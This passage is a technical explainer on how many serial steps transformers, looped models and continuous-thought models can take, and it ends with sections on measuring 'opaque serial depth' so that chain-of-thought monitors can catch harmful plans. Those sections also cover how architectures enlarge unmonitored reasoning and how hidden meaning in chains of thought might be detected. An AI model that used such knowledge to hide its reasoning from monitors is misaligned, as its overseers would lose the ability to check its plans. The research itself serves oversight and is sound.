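| Arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 47.6 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Edit distance | 72.9 | 86.2 | 90.7 | 80.9 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

The result for shuffles matches the doubling method. Combining 64 shuffles in pairs until one is left takes six rounds, and with only four repetitions the network did no better than guessing among the 120 possible arrangements. On edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one word into another, the network still did better with 64 written tokens than with eight repetitions.

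Counting steps favours looping, because a repetition usually takes much more computation than writing a token. A repetition recomputes the vector at every position, whereas a written token adds only one new position and reuses stored results for the others. For a question of 10,000 tokens, repeating a block once takes roughly as much work as running the same block for 10,000 written tokens. Xu and Sato defend counting steps on grounds of speed, since writing one token at a time leaves most of the hardware idle. A limit on serial steps therefore favours a looped model, but a limit on total operations may favour a model that writes tokens.

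Written steps have two other possible advantages, randomness and memory. A model can choose each token at random, which lets it estimate how many solutions a problem has by sampling. Xu and Sato prove that looped transformers, which compute deterministically between output tokens, can't always match this. But they assume that some of these estimates require randomness, and most complexity theorists expect that efficient algorithms can always do without it. A chain of thought also keeps every token it writes, while a loop overwrites its vectors. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that the two methods differ in computational power when the looped model carries only a compressed state forward.

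A model can also both repeat its layers and write tokens. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) starts from a known construction in which a transformer simulates a Turing machine by writing tokens, and replaces L consecutive steps with L repetitions of the layers for each token. With L = 10, the network writes a tenth as many tokens and needs to read back over a tenth as many. L has a maximum that depends on how much memory the simulated machine uses. The proof also assumes that the network's stored keys and values have the right contents at the start, and the paper reports no experiments.

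Even so, the construction shows that a model can take more serial steps than its chain of thought contains, because only every Lth state appears in the text. Zhou and Lu suspect that such models would be hard to train, because ordinary training on text gives no direct feedback on the hidden steps.

### A whole search frontier in one vector

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", is a 2024 method in which the model uses its final vector as the input at the next position instead of picking a token. Each vector fed back this way is a "continuous thought".

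In the path problem, a written token can name only one node. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a continuous thought can hold every node the search has reached so far. They give each node v its own vector uᵥ, of length 1 and perpendicular to all the others. If V_c is the set of nodes within c steps of the start, the cth continuous thought is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) × (the sum of uᵥ over all nodes v in V_c)

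where |V_c| is the number of nodes in the set. Suppose the running example has an extra edge, 1→4. The search starts with u₁. The next thought is (u₁ + u₃ + u₄)/√3, the one after that also contains u₈, and the third contains u₅, so there is a path from 1 to 5.

Two layers are enough to take each step:

1. The first layer copies the source and target of every edge onto a marker token that follows the edge in the text.
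2. In the second layer, the current thought serves as the query and each edge's source as the key. The product of (u₁ + u₃ + u₄)/√3 with u₃ is about 0.58, while its product with u₈ is 0. Attention therefore selects the edges that leave nodes already reached and adds their targets to the thought.
3. The feedforward stage removes nodes with very small weights, which are noise, and makes the other weights equal. Normalisation brings the vector back to length 1.

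This is breadth-first search with one thought per round. It needs as many thoughts as the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between any two connected nodes. For a graph with 1,000 nodes, 10,000 edges and a diameter of 10, ten thoughts are enough, whereas writing out the search edge by edge takes on the order of 10,000 tokens.

The "superposition" vector is in effect a list with a yes or no for each node, and nothing about it is quantum. If the nodes' vectors are exactly perpendicular, it needs at least as many entries as there are nodes, so larger graphs need a wider network. The method also helps little when the graph is long and thin, because it needs as many thoughts as the path has edges. Xu and Sato's theorem about looping applies to continuous thoughts too. It implies that about log n thoughts are enough if the vector's size may grow as a larger power of the number of nodes, so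 that it can hold information about every pair of nodes.

Zhu and colleagues leave open whether some written chain of thought could find paths almost as quickly as continuous thoughts do. Amiri and colleagues prove that a written search needs at least about as many tokens as the graph has edges. This doesn't settle the question, because their proof uses long, thin graphs, where the number of continuous thoughts must also grow in proportion to the number of edges.

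### Whether training produces this kind of search

Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer network with continuous thoughts on ProsQA, a set of made-up logic puzzles that amount to finding paths three or four steps long. It reached almost perfect accuracy, while a two-layer network with a written chain of thought got about 75 per cent and a 12-layer one got 83 per cent. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The written chains listed only the correct path, so those networks had to choose the right branch without exploring the others. Amiri and colleagues found that small networks that write out a full breadth-first search do much better on path problems.

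The vectors inside the trained network resembled those in the proof. Each continuous thought was much closer to the nodes within reach than to the rest, and closest to those the search had just reached. The network developed this pattern even though its training examples showed only the correct path.

Pretrained language models don't seem to learn the same thing. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, adapted GPT-2 and three other pretrained models to use continuous thoughts on ProsQA. Removing the thoughts afterwards lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, because the models had learned to find the answer in a single pass and then carry it forward unchanged. Small networks trained from scratch did depend on their thoughts. Without them, the accuracy of a two-layer network fell from 94.5 to 13.8 per cent. Longer vectors helped these networks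 much more than extra layers did, as one would expect if each vector has to hold a set of nodes.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested a method that needs no training. Instead of one token's embedding, the model receives an average of several, weighted by the probability it assigns to each token. In QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason, the result was almost the same as if it had received only the most probable token. One token had nearly all the weight from the start, and the average uncertainty was about that of a 96-to-4 split between two tokens.

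Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*. Perturbing written reasoning changed the answers, but perturbing Coconut's vectors had little effect, and the models relied on shortcuts in the data. The continuous thoughts in such a model may do no more than filler tokens would.

A different way of training gives better results on problems that require planning. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) had networks feed back several vectors before choosing a token, and trained each vector to predict a token further ahead. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for this method, pause tokens and ordinary training.

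| Task | Ordinary training | Pause tokens | Vectors fed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| Sudoku, 9 × 9 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
| ProsQA | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
| Mazes | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

On full-size Sudokus, extra width alone did not improve results, while feedback almost tripled the number of correct solutions. Some of that gain may come from training rather than extra depth, because only the networks with feedback were trained to predict several tokens ahead.

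## Which kinds of search fit in a fixed number of layers, and which do not?

A network can compare a million options in the same number of layers as two, if it has room for them all and can evaluate each one separately. A search needs more layers only when some of its steps depend on the results of others. The number of steps that must happen one after another is fixed for some searches and grows with the size of the problem for others. Some searches also have so many candidates that even a long chain of thought is too short.

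### Scoring a list of candidates

Suppose a manager has a score for how well each pair of 100 applicants works together, and wants to choose the team of three with the highest total score. There are 161,700 possible teams. A network can give each team its own blank token, add up the three pair scores there, and use one attention head to find the highest total. With more applicants, the network needs more blank tokens but no more layers.

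This kind of search fits in one forward pass if the number of candidates is polynomial in the input length and the scoring is in TC0. Adding, multiplying and checking constraints all qualify. So does any score that another fixed-depth network can compute in one pass, such as a learned estimate of how promising an option is.

Teams of three meet the first condition, but teams of half the applicants do not, because there are about 10²⁹ such teams. The second condition can fail even when there are few candidates. If the candidates are 20 starting positions for a simulation and the score is the outcome after a thousand time steps, running the simulations side by side doesn't shorten any of them.

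### Looking a fixed number of moves ahead

Looking ahead a fixed number of moves in a game fits too. Suppose a player can make move A or move B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to positions worth 5 and −1 to the player, and the replies to B lead to 2 and 3. The opponent will pick the reply that is worse for the player, so A is worth −1, B is worth 2, and the player should choose B. A network can work out and score all four final positions in parallel, then take both minimums at once, then take the maximum.

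A ply is a single move by one player. Each extra ply of search adds a fixed number of layers, some to update the position and some to take a maximum or minimum as scores are passed back up the search tree. The width grows much faster. With 30 legal moves per position, three plies lead to 27,000 final positions and six lead to 729 million. If each final position takes one blank token, a text of 256,000 tokens can hold the final positions for three plies but not the 810,000 for four.

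Chess programs avoid most of this work by pruning. Once a program has calculated that B is worth 2 and that one reply to A leads to −1, it can skip the other reply, because A can't be worth more than −1. If the program tries the best moves first, pruning cuts the 729 million positions to about 54,000. But it can skip a position only after evaluating others. Pruning therefore takes fewer operations but more serial steps than the wide search, so it is better under a cap on total operations and worse under a cap on serial steps.

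Look-ahead stops fitting in a fixed number of layers if its depth grows with the problem. With two moves per position and a depth of log₂ n plies, there are only n final positions. If each is a win or a loss, deciding who wins means evaluating a logical formula with alternating levels of AND and OR, and no fixed number of layers can do that for every n unless TC0 equals NC1.

### Doubling the search radius

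A path search can look much further ahead than a game search of the same width, because all routes to a node can share the work of searching onward from it. Adding 1→2 and 5→7 to the running example gives the edges 1→2, 1→3, 3→8, 8→5 and 5→7. The task is to choose which edge to take from 1 to reach 7.

For each node, the network first lists the nodes within one step, including the node itself. It then merges the lists of all the nodes on that list, which gives the nodes within two steps. Merging again gives the nodes within four steps.

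| From | Within 1 step | Within 2 steps | Within 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 8, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3, 8 | 3, 8, 5 | 3, 8, 5, 7 |
| 8 | 8, 5 | 8, 5, 7 | 8, 5, 7 |
| 5 | 5, 7 | 5, 7 | 5, 7 |

After two rounds of merging, 7 is on the list for 3 but not the list for 2, so the right move from 1 is to 3.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) constructs a transformer that does this. Each edge has one token that stores the lists for both of its ends, and each list has one entry per node in the graph. To merge lists, an attention head uses an edge's list as the query, the starting nodes of all edges as the keys, and the lists for those starting nodes as the values. The head adds up the lists of exactly the nodes that the edge's list already contains.

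In a network with k layers, the first layer copies information about each edge onto one token, the second collects each node's neighbours, and the last chooses a move. Each of the k − 3 layers in between doubles the radius. The network therefore knows what lies within 2^(k−3) steps of every neighbour of the current node. Counting the move to that neighbour, its horizon is

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps. This is 3 for four layers, 5 for five layers and 129 for ten. In the example, 7 is four steps from 1. The four-layer network can't see it, so it tries the neighbour with the lowest number, 2, and has to come back. The five-layer network goes straight to 3.

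The construction needs wide vectors and high precision. The vectors have about 19 entries for every node in the graph. These entries count routes instead of just recording whether one exists, and the counts grow enormously with each doubling. For 100 nodes and ten layers, the proof allows for counts of about 550 digits. A feedforward stage that reset every positive count to 1 would avoid such large counts.

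The network also isn't guaranteed to take the shortest path. If one edge leads straight to the target and another leads to a neighbour one step away from it, both moves pass the test, and the network may take the longer route. Ma and Sojoudi calculate how much a stronger rule, which always picks the neighbour nearest to the target, would help. With 1,000 reachable nodes, a search with a horizon of one step can take up to 998 times as many moves as the shortest path. With a horizon of 129 steps, the worst case is about 14 times as many. They don't show that their transformer can follow this stronger rule.

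### Depth-first search with two layers

The look-ahead network writes its moves as a chain of thought, one node per token, and backs up when it reaches a dead end. Without look-ahead, this is ordinary depth-first search, and two layers are enough for it.

In the second layer, one head raises the score of every node that an edge from the current node leads to and lowers the score of every node already in the chain, so only unvisited neighbours keep a positive score. Another head gives a lower score to the node from which the search first reached the current node, so the network backs up to it only when the current node has no unvisited neighbour. In the example, the network might write 1, 2, 1, 3, 8, 5, 7.

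A single layer can find the next node only if it is extremely wide. Each edge appears in the text as a start token followed by an end token, so the network needs the end token that comes right after the current node. In the first layer, an end token's attention score can't depend on the token before it, so the head can't pick out the right end token and must retrieve information about all of them. Ma and Sojoudi prove that for dense graphs with N nodes, the product of heads, vector length and bits per entry must grow like N². With two layers, N log N is enough, because the first layer copies each start token onto the end token next to it. For 1,000 nodes, that is roughly 10,000 bits instead of a million, ignoring constant factors.

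The search takes at most 2N − 2 moves, because it enters each node except the starting one once and backs out of it at most once. This confirms Merrill and Sabharwal's suspicion that a transformer needs far fewer than n² tokens, at least for networks whose vectors grow with the graph.

Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training can find the second layer's attention scores, though they set the first layer and several other matrices by hand. All the training examples use a single graph shape, a short chain leading to a hub with several dead ends, with the node labels shuffled. The trained network still makes valid moves in every graph with the same number of nodes. In an experiment with 16 nodes, it eventually chose correctly in all 64,325 test situations, which came from 300 random graphs. The proof covers only the two-layer search, not whether training would also find the look-ahead.

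### Paths of any length

A network with a fixed number of layers can search only up to some maximum distance, and the target may be further away. The number of layers therefore has to grow with the graph unless TC0 equals NL, and about log n rounds of doubling are enough. Assuming that TC0 and NL differ doesn't rule out slower growth, such as log log n. The claim that log n rounds are necessary depends on a stronger assumption, the conjecture about parallel computers that Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky used.

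Extra width can extend the search further in each round. With a blank token for every combination of a start node, two intermediate nodes and an end node, each round triples the radius instead of doubling it. But with polynomial width, this method multiplies the radius by only a fixed factor per round, so the number of rounds still grows like log n.

Depth is unlikely to limit path-finding in graphs of realistic size. By Ma and Sojoudi's formula, a 100-layer network has a horizon of more than 10²⁹ steps. Width is a much tighter limit. In this construction, vectors with 16,000 entries can represent about 840 nodes, and 13 layers are enough to cover every path in a graph of that size. So the theorem that one forward pass cannot find paths in general gives little reason to doubt that a large model can plan a route among a few hundred places without a chain of thought.

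### Planning when chance plays a part

In many planning problems, an action doesn't always have the same result. The standard model for these problems is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the rewards. A policy assigns an action to each state, and the task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

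Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that this task is complete for P. They also proved that fast parallel algorithms exist if every action has only one possible outcome, whether the plan has a fixed number of steps or runs forever.

When outcomes are certain, a plan is a path with rewards on it, so the doubling method still works if its table stores the best total reward between each pair of states and each round keeps the midpoint with the highest sum.

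When outcomes are random, the first half of a plan leads to a mixture of possible midpoints. One plan might lead to X or Y with equal probability, and another to Z for certain. Which is better depends on the values of X, Y and Z, which depend on the second half of the plan. A table for the first half would therefore have to keep every mixture that might be best, and there can be exponentially many. The usual method works backwards from the last step instead. Each step is simple, but it depends on the values computed for the step that follows it in the plan.

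One can turn any circuit of AND and OR gates into a planning problem of this kind. Each gate becomes a state. At an OR gate, the planner chooses which of the gate's two inputs to go to next. At an AND gate, a coin toss determines the next input. The reward is 1 for reaching an input bit of 1 and 0 for reaching an input bit of 0. The planner can achieve an expected reward of 1 exactly when the circuit outputs 1.

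For "(x or y) and z" with x = 1, y = 0 and z = 0, the planner can guarantee a win from the OR gate by choosing x. But the coin toss at the AND gate leads to z half the time, so the expected reward is 1/2. NOT gates are unnecessary, because a circuit can compute the opposite of every value alongside it. A fast parallel method for planning could therefore be used to evaluate any circuit, and P would equal NC.

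Otherwise, planning with chance takes more serial steps than any fixed power of log n, whether the model writes them out or repeats its layers, but a polynomial number is enough.

An approximate plan can be far easier to compute than an exact one. Suppose each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10 per cent and no single reward exceeds 1, so the total is at most 10. Rewards in the distant future then hardly matter, and after 44 rounds of working backwards, the estimated value of every state is within 0.1 of the exact value, regardless of the number of states. Each round takes a fixed number of layers, so for a fixed discount and a fixed margin of error, this kind of planning fits in a fixed-depth network.

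### When the order of the search matters

A simple way to schedule meetings is to go through a list in order and accept each meeting unless it clashes with one already accepted. If A clashes with B, B with C, and C with D, this method accepts A and C. Without A, it accepts B and D. A change at the top of the list can therefore affect every later decision. Working out which meetings the method accepts is P-complete.

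The problem becomes much easier to parallelise if any set of compatible meetings will do, as long as no other meeting can be added to it. In the 1980s Michael Luby found a method that uses random choices to build such a set in about log n rounds. The serial depth comes from requiring the particular set that the list order produces.

John Reif proved in 1985 that if a depth-first search must try each node's edges in a fixed order, deciding which of two nodes it visits first is P-complete. But deciding whether a path exists, which is usually the reason for searching, is only NL-complete. So a model may need a long chain of thought to reproduce the steps of a serial search, even when finding the answer doesn't require one.

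### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that progress on many important machine learning problems, including reasoning and decision making, requires more serial steps, not just more parallel computation. They define a problem as inherently serial if it lies outside NC. Their examples of such problems include predicting physical systems, making sequences of decisions and answering mathematical questions.

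For decisions, a proven theorem covers even rough approximations. An agent sees a circuit with its input bits, and next to it a simple chain of gates of known length, all of which output 1. The agent first chooses the circuit or the chain, then picks gates from it. If all the picked gates output 1, the reward is the depth of the deepest gate picked. Otherwise it is zero. The first choice shows whether the agent expects to find a gate that outputs 1 deeper in the circuit than the end of the chain.

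One could use a good agent to estimate how deep the 1s in a circuit go by offering it chains of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on in parallel. For a circuit of 1,000 gates, 11 comparisons are enough. But estimating this depth is P-complete, even to within a constant factor. So unless P equals NC, every parallel decision rule will, for any fraction such as 1 per cent, earn less than that fraction of the best possible reward in some case.

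Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's result on planning with certain outcomes assumes that the input lists every state and reward. The circuit example also has no randomness, but its input doesn't list these, so the two don't conflict. A state in the example is the set of gates picked so far, so 1,000 gates allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, and finding the reward for a choice requires evaluating the circuit. This evaluation is the serial part, since there are only 1,000 gates to choose from.

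The evidence from trained systems is suggestive but less clear. Liu and colleagues cite these results:

- In the board game Hex, programs played better when their tree search examined more positions.
- In a simulated humanoid robot, a control network with eight layers of width 256 did better than one with four layers of width 4,096.
- On mathematics problems, longer chains of reasoning beat majority votes among shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens.

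The Hex result doesn't separate serial steps from total work, because examining more positions increases both. The mathematics result holds the number of tokens constant, but a majority vote is a weak use of parallel computation, since the separate attempts can't share partial results. A parallel method that combined those partial results might do better.

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) also finds that serial and parallel scaling differ in two evaluations of AI agents. The paper attributes this to the number of tokens an agent needs to complete a given task, which varies little on a logarithmic scale. If a task nearly always takes about 100,000 tokens, ten attempts of 10,000 tokens each will rarely solve it.

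The hypothesis is convincing as a claim that parallel computation can't always replace serial computation, but less convincing as a guide to which tasks need long chains. Decision problems range from easily parallel to P-complete and beyond, depending on whether they involve chance and how their states are described. Liu and colleagues start their argument about mathematics from GSM8K, a set of school problems, and note that the solutions resemble circuits of arithmetic operations. Evaluating such circuits is hard to parallelise in general, but a typical GSM8K problem takes only two to eight steps. Liu and colleagues accept that many practical cases may have parallel solutions, and that parallel approximations may often be good enough.

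Their line between parallel and serial problems also differs from the one that matters for a single forward pass. They count every problem in NC as parallel, including finding directed paths and tracking five-cup shuffles, which a single pass probably can't do at every input size. The theorem also doesn't rule out that long serial training could produce a policy that then runs quickly.

The same paper shows that more steps do not always add serial computation. Diffusion models start from random noise and refine it over many steps. Liu and colleagues prove that if the underlying network is in TC0, has learned to remove noise accurately, and produces an answer of fixed size, the problems the model solves are still in TC0, even with unlimited steps. This is because a constant number of steps already approximates the final result well. A poorly trained network, or one with a different training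 objective, might escape this limit.

### Exponentially many candidates

Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for its variables makes a logical formula true. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ choices. A shallow circuit can check any one of them. If the formula is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", one level of OR gates tests the conditions and an AND gate combines the results. A transformer could therefore check a proposed solution in one forward pass, but there are too many possible solutions to check them all.

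Even with a chain of thought of polynomial length, a transformer can solve every case of satisfiability only if P equals NP. But this limit is about the worst case. Programs called SAT solvers often handle formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, because practical formulas tend to have structure that rules out most choices early.

Planning can have the same problem when the input describes the states indirectly. A machine with 100 switches has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. The doubling method would need only 100 rounds to find a path between any two of them, but its table would have 2²⁰⁰ entries, so the size of the table rules this search out rather than the number of serial steps. In general, planning problems of this kind are complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a machine can solve with polynomial memory and no limit on time. A transformer with a polynomial-length chain of thought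 therefore cannot solve them unless P equals PSPACE.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning is also PSPACE-complete if the planner can observe the state only partially. The planner must then base its actions on the history of its observations, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues analyzed many combinations of policy type and problem description in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*. The resulting problems range from ones in highly parallel classes such as NL to ones that need exponential memory.

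For generalised chess, the limit does not depend on an unproven conjecture. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding who wins from a given position on an n × n board is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. By the time hierarchy theorem, EXPTIME is larger than P, so this problem is outside P. No transformer with a chain of thought of polynomial length can therefore play perfectly from every position on boards of every size.

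This result depends on allowing games to last exponentially many moves. If a rule ends the game after a polynomial number of moves, the problem is in PSPACE, and the limit again depends on an unproved assumption. The theorem does not directly apply to the ordinary 8 × 8 board, which has a fixed number of positions, or to play that is strong but not perfect.

Planning with chance can reach EXPTIME as well, if the input gives the number of steps in binary. One million takes only 20 binary digits to write, and each extra digit doubles the number of steps the planner has to work back through.

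The table assumes polynomial width. "Serial depth" counts layers, repetitions or written steps, and n is the length of the input.

| Type of search | Serial depth | Assumption behind the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring polynomially many candidates, with shallow scoring | Fixed | None, it fits |
| Looking a fixed number of moves ahead in a game | Fixed, but width grows exponentially with the number of moves | None, it fits |
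| Finding a path within a fixed radius r | Fixed, about log r layers | None, it fits |
| Finding a path of any length | Grows with n, and log n is enough | TC0 ≠ NL |
| Planning with certain outcomes and listed states | Grows with n, and a power of log n is enough | TC0 ≠ NL |
| Exact planning with chance events and listed states | More than any power of log n, and a polynomial is enough | P ≠ NC |
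| Choosing greedily in a fixed order | More than any power of log n, and a polynomial is enough | P ≠ NC |
| Satisfiability | No polynomial chain is enough | P ≠ NP |
| Planning with hidden or indirectly described states | No polynomial chain is enough | P ≠ PSPACE |
| Perfect play in generalised chess, with no limit on the length of games | No polynomial chain is enough | None, the limit is proved |

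## How many serial steps can a real model take between readable tokens?

The theorems about fixed-depth transformers concern inputs that grow without limit, but a real model has one size and a maximum input length. Finding out how much a particular model could compute before it has to output a readable token therefore requires counting its serial steps.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (March 2026), Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind define a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without passing through a step that people can read. They want this number to be low because, if a model can do long serial reasoning only by writing it out, a monitor that reads the chain of thought has a chance of catching a harmful plan.

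### Counting gates instead of layers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues count serial steps in gates. Layers are a poor unit because developers use the word for different things, and an attention layer does far more than a single matrix multiplication. Each wire in their circuits carries a number with a fixed number of bits. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number, such as setting it to zero if it is negative. Each gate counts as one step. Adding n numbers in pairs takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ steps, where the brackets mean rounding up.

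Their worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output:

1. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and sets negative results to zero. This takes 2 steps.
2. Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds the products (2 steps) and sets negative results to zero (1 step), for a total of 4.
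3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), for a total of 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues join all the forward passes behind a language model's answer into one large circuit and mark some of its nodes as interpretable, including the question, the answer and every written token. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path with no interpretable node between its two ends. In a standard transformer, only tokens carry results back to the first layer, so this path lies within a single forward pass, even if the chain of thought has 100,000 tokens.

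### Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out the depth of Gemma 3, a family of Google models with public weights. T is the number of tokens in the text.

| Model | Layers | Depth | Depth at maximum text length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

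In the smallest model, 22 of the 26 layers can attend only to the last 512 tokens, and each takes 169 steps. The other four attend to the whole text and take 181 steps each at the maximum length. Turning the first token into a vector and the last vector into a prediction adds 48 steps. Doubling the text length adds only 8 steps.

These numbers are upper bounds. A network's depth is defined as the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, and nobody knows how to find that circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measured the depth of one circuit that computes the function, but a much shallower one may exist.

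They also published a program that calculates a bound from a model's code. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28 per cent higher than those calculated by hand, because it misses some shortcuts. The program gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which has many feedforward blocks side by side and uses only a few for each token. It gave 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses about as many parameters per token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than ordinary ones, but the comparison is uneven because the mixture-of-experts model has 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48. They also used a text length of 512 tokens for one and 128,000 for the other, though by the formula in the table, that accounts for only about 130 steps of the difference.

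### A second way of counting

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a variant that it wants AI companies to publish for their models. In this variant, a gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit may have at most 10²⁶ gates. For example, one gate can multiply two numbers by fixed weights, add the results and set a negative sum to zero. Because these gates are more powerful, the same network needs fewer steps. Redwood Research gets a depth of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B instead of 4,490. Depths are therefore comparable only if they come from the same method.

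For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ length⌉ + 17)

where width is the number of entries in each position's vector and length is the number of tokens in the text. The formula assumes that every layer attends to the whole text and that the feedforward stage is four times as wide as the vectors. Take a model with 64 layers, a width of 8,192 and a length of 131,072. Since 8,192 = 2¹³ and 131,072 = 2¹⁷, the depth is

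64 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 64 × 86 = 5,504.

Doubling the length adds 64 steps and doubling the width adds 256, but doubling the number of layers adds 5,504.

According to Redwood Research, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. In these models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, depth will double only every three to four years. Developers have instead added serial computation by having models write longer chains of thought.

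### What a depth of thousands allows

Gemma 3 27B has a depth of 11,662, but most of those steps are fixed parts of large sums, so the model can't take 11,662 steps of reasoning between readable tokens. In a typical layer of the 1B model, 77 of the 169 steps add up numbers across the 1,152 entries of a vector, and the network can't use them for anything else. Each layer lets a position look something up once and then process what it found. Following links through a long table by the direct method takes one layer per link, so 62 layers can follow about 62 links.

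Methods that work in parallel, such as the doubling method for paths, get much further with the same layers.

A real model's depth is also large by the standards of the circuit classes. A text of 128,000 tokens, at 18 bits each, has about 2.3 million bits, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 21. Finding a path takes circuits whose depth grows like (log n)², which is about 450 here if we ignore constant factors, and (log n)³ is about 9,400. A model 11,662 gates deep exceeds both, and it counts as "shallow" only because its depth would stay almost the same for far longer texts.

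An upper bound on depth would rule out a task only if every reasonably sized circuit for it were deeper than the bound. Nobody can prove this for natural tasks of realistic size. Showing that any problem in P needs more than a constant multiple of log n depth would already separate P from NC1. The post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who has been asking circuit complexity experts about such bounds. Their shared view so far is that limiting a circuit's depth helps little unless the limit is very low.

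How much computation a proposed threshold allows also depends on how serial operations are counted. The same post cites Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, who suggested that a model still relies mainly on text if every path of more than 100,000 serial operations passes through words. Roger counts about 400 operations in one forward pass of GPT-3, so the model could run its layers 250 times without exceeding that threshold. Redwood Research's formula gives the same forward pass a depth of about 8,000, so 13 runs would exceed it.

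### What counts as readable

The result also depends on which nodes someone marks as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they have no precise definition of the term. They suggest two tests. One is whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text at that node alone. The other is whether training shaped the node mainly to imitate human writing. Chains of thought in models trained only on text and human feedback pass the second test easily. Reinforcement learning on hard problems weakens the case for calling a chain interpretable, because it rewards the chain for being useful, whether or not people can follow it.

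Paraphrasing a chain of thought can test whether it carries hidden meaning. If the model uses only the ordinary meaning of the words, it should perform equally well with the paraphrase.

Redwood Research uses a stricter rule, which counts tokens as readable only if the model learned to use them by imitating text, code or other material people can understand, and no later training makes them encode something else. Developers can therefore work out the depth before they train a model. The drawback is that a chain still counts as readable even if ordinary reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish.

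The two methods give different counts of serial steps for models that feed a weighted average of several tokens back in as input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count these averages as interpretable, partly because only a few tokens seem to matter in practice. Redwood Research would not, because the model's training on text never included such mixtures. For a chain of 1,000 averages, the two counts differ by a factor of about 1,000.

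Even a readable node shows a result without showing how the model reached it. Text diffusion models, for example, revise a whole draft at each step. If one draft gives the answer as 8 and the next as 7, a reader can see that the answer changed but not why.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise another objection, about the search for the shallowest circuit. A lookup table of every possible input and its answer is very shallow, but a model that reasons for a million hidden steps is not harmless just because such a table could replace it. Their definition excludes the table by requiring the circuit's size to be polynomial in the number of parameters. That requirement has no clear meaning for a single network of fixed size, so Redwood Research sets a limit of 10²⁶ gates instead. Some other shallow circuit might still fit within either limit, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that experts might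 consider only "natural" circuits.

The count can also be too high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs a small normalisation procedure twice in each of its 61 layers, and each run has many iterations. These iterations add about 12,200 steps by Redwood Research's count. But the procedure works on just 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters, so it can't do any reasoning. Redwood Research calls this a flaw in its definition.

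### How a model's design changes its depth

Letting unread information return to earlier layers has a much larger effect than differences of this size. The table shows how depth grows in different designs. Its figures for the 64-layer model above are rough and ignore some constant factors.

| Design | Opaque depth grows with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Layers | 5,504 |
| Looped transformer | Layers × loops | 22,000 for 4 loops |
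| Recurrent network | Layers + tokens | 1.7 million for 131,072 tokens |
| Continuous chain of thought | Layers × thoughts | 5.5 million for 1,000 thoughts |
| Looped transformer with shared caches | Layers × loops × tokens | 27 million for 1,000 tokens and 5 extra loops per token |
| Black-box memory | Number of times the model rewrites its memory | No limit |

A recurrent network carries a hidden state from each token to the next within the same layer. A path of computation can move up a layer or across to the next token, but never back down, so its length is at most the number of layers plus the number of tokens. Each continuous thought adds a full pass through the layers. Black-box memory consists of stored vectors that a model can read and rewrite across many conversations. Because the model can build on these vectors indefinitely, neither the model's size nor the length of one text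 limits the serial depth.

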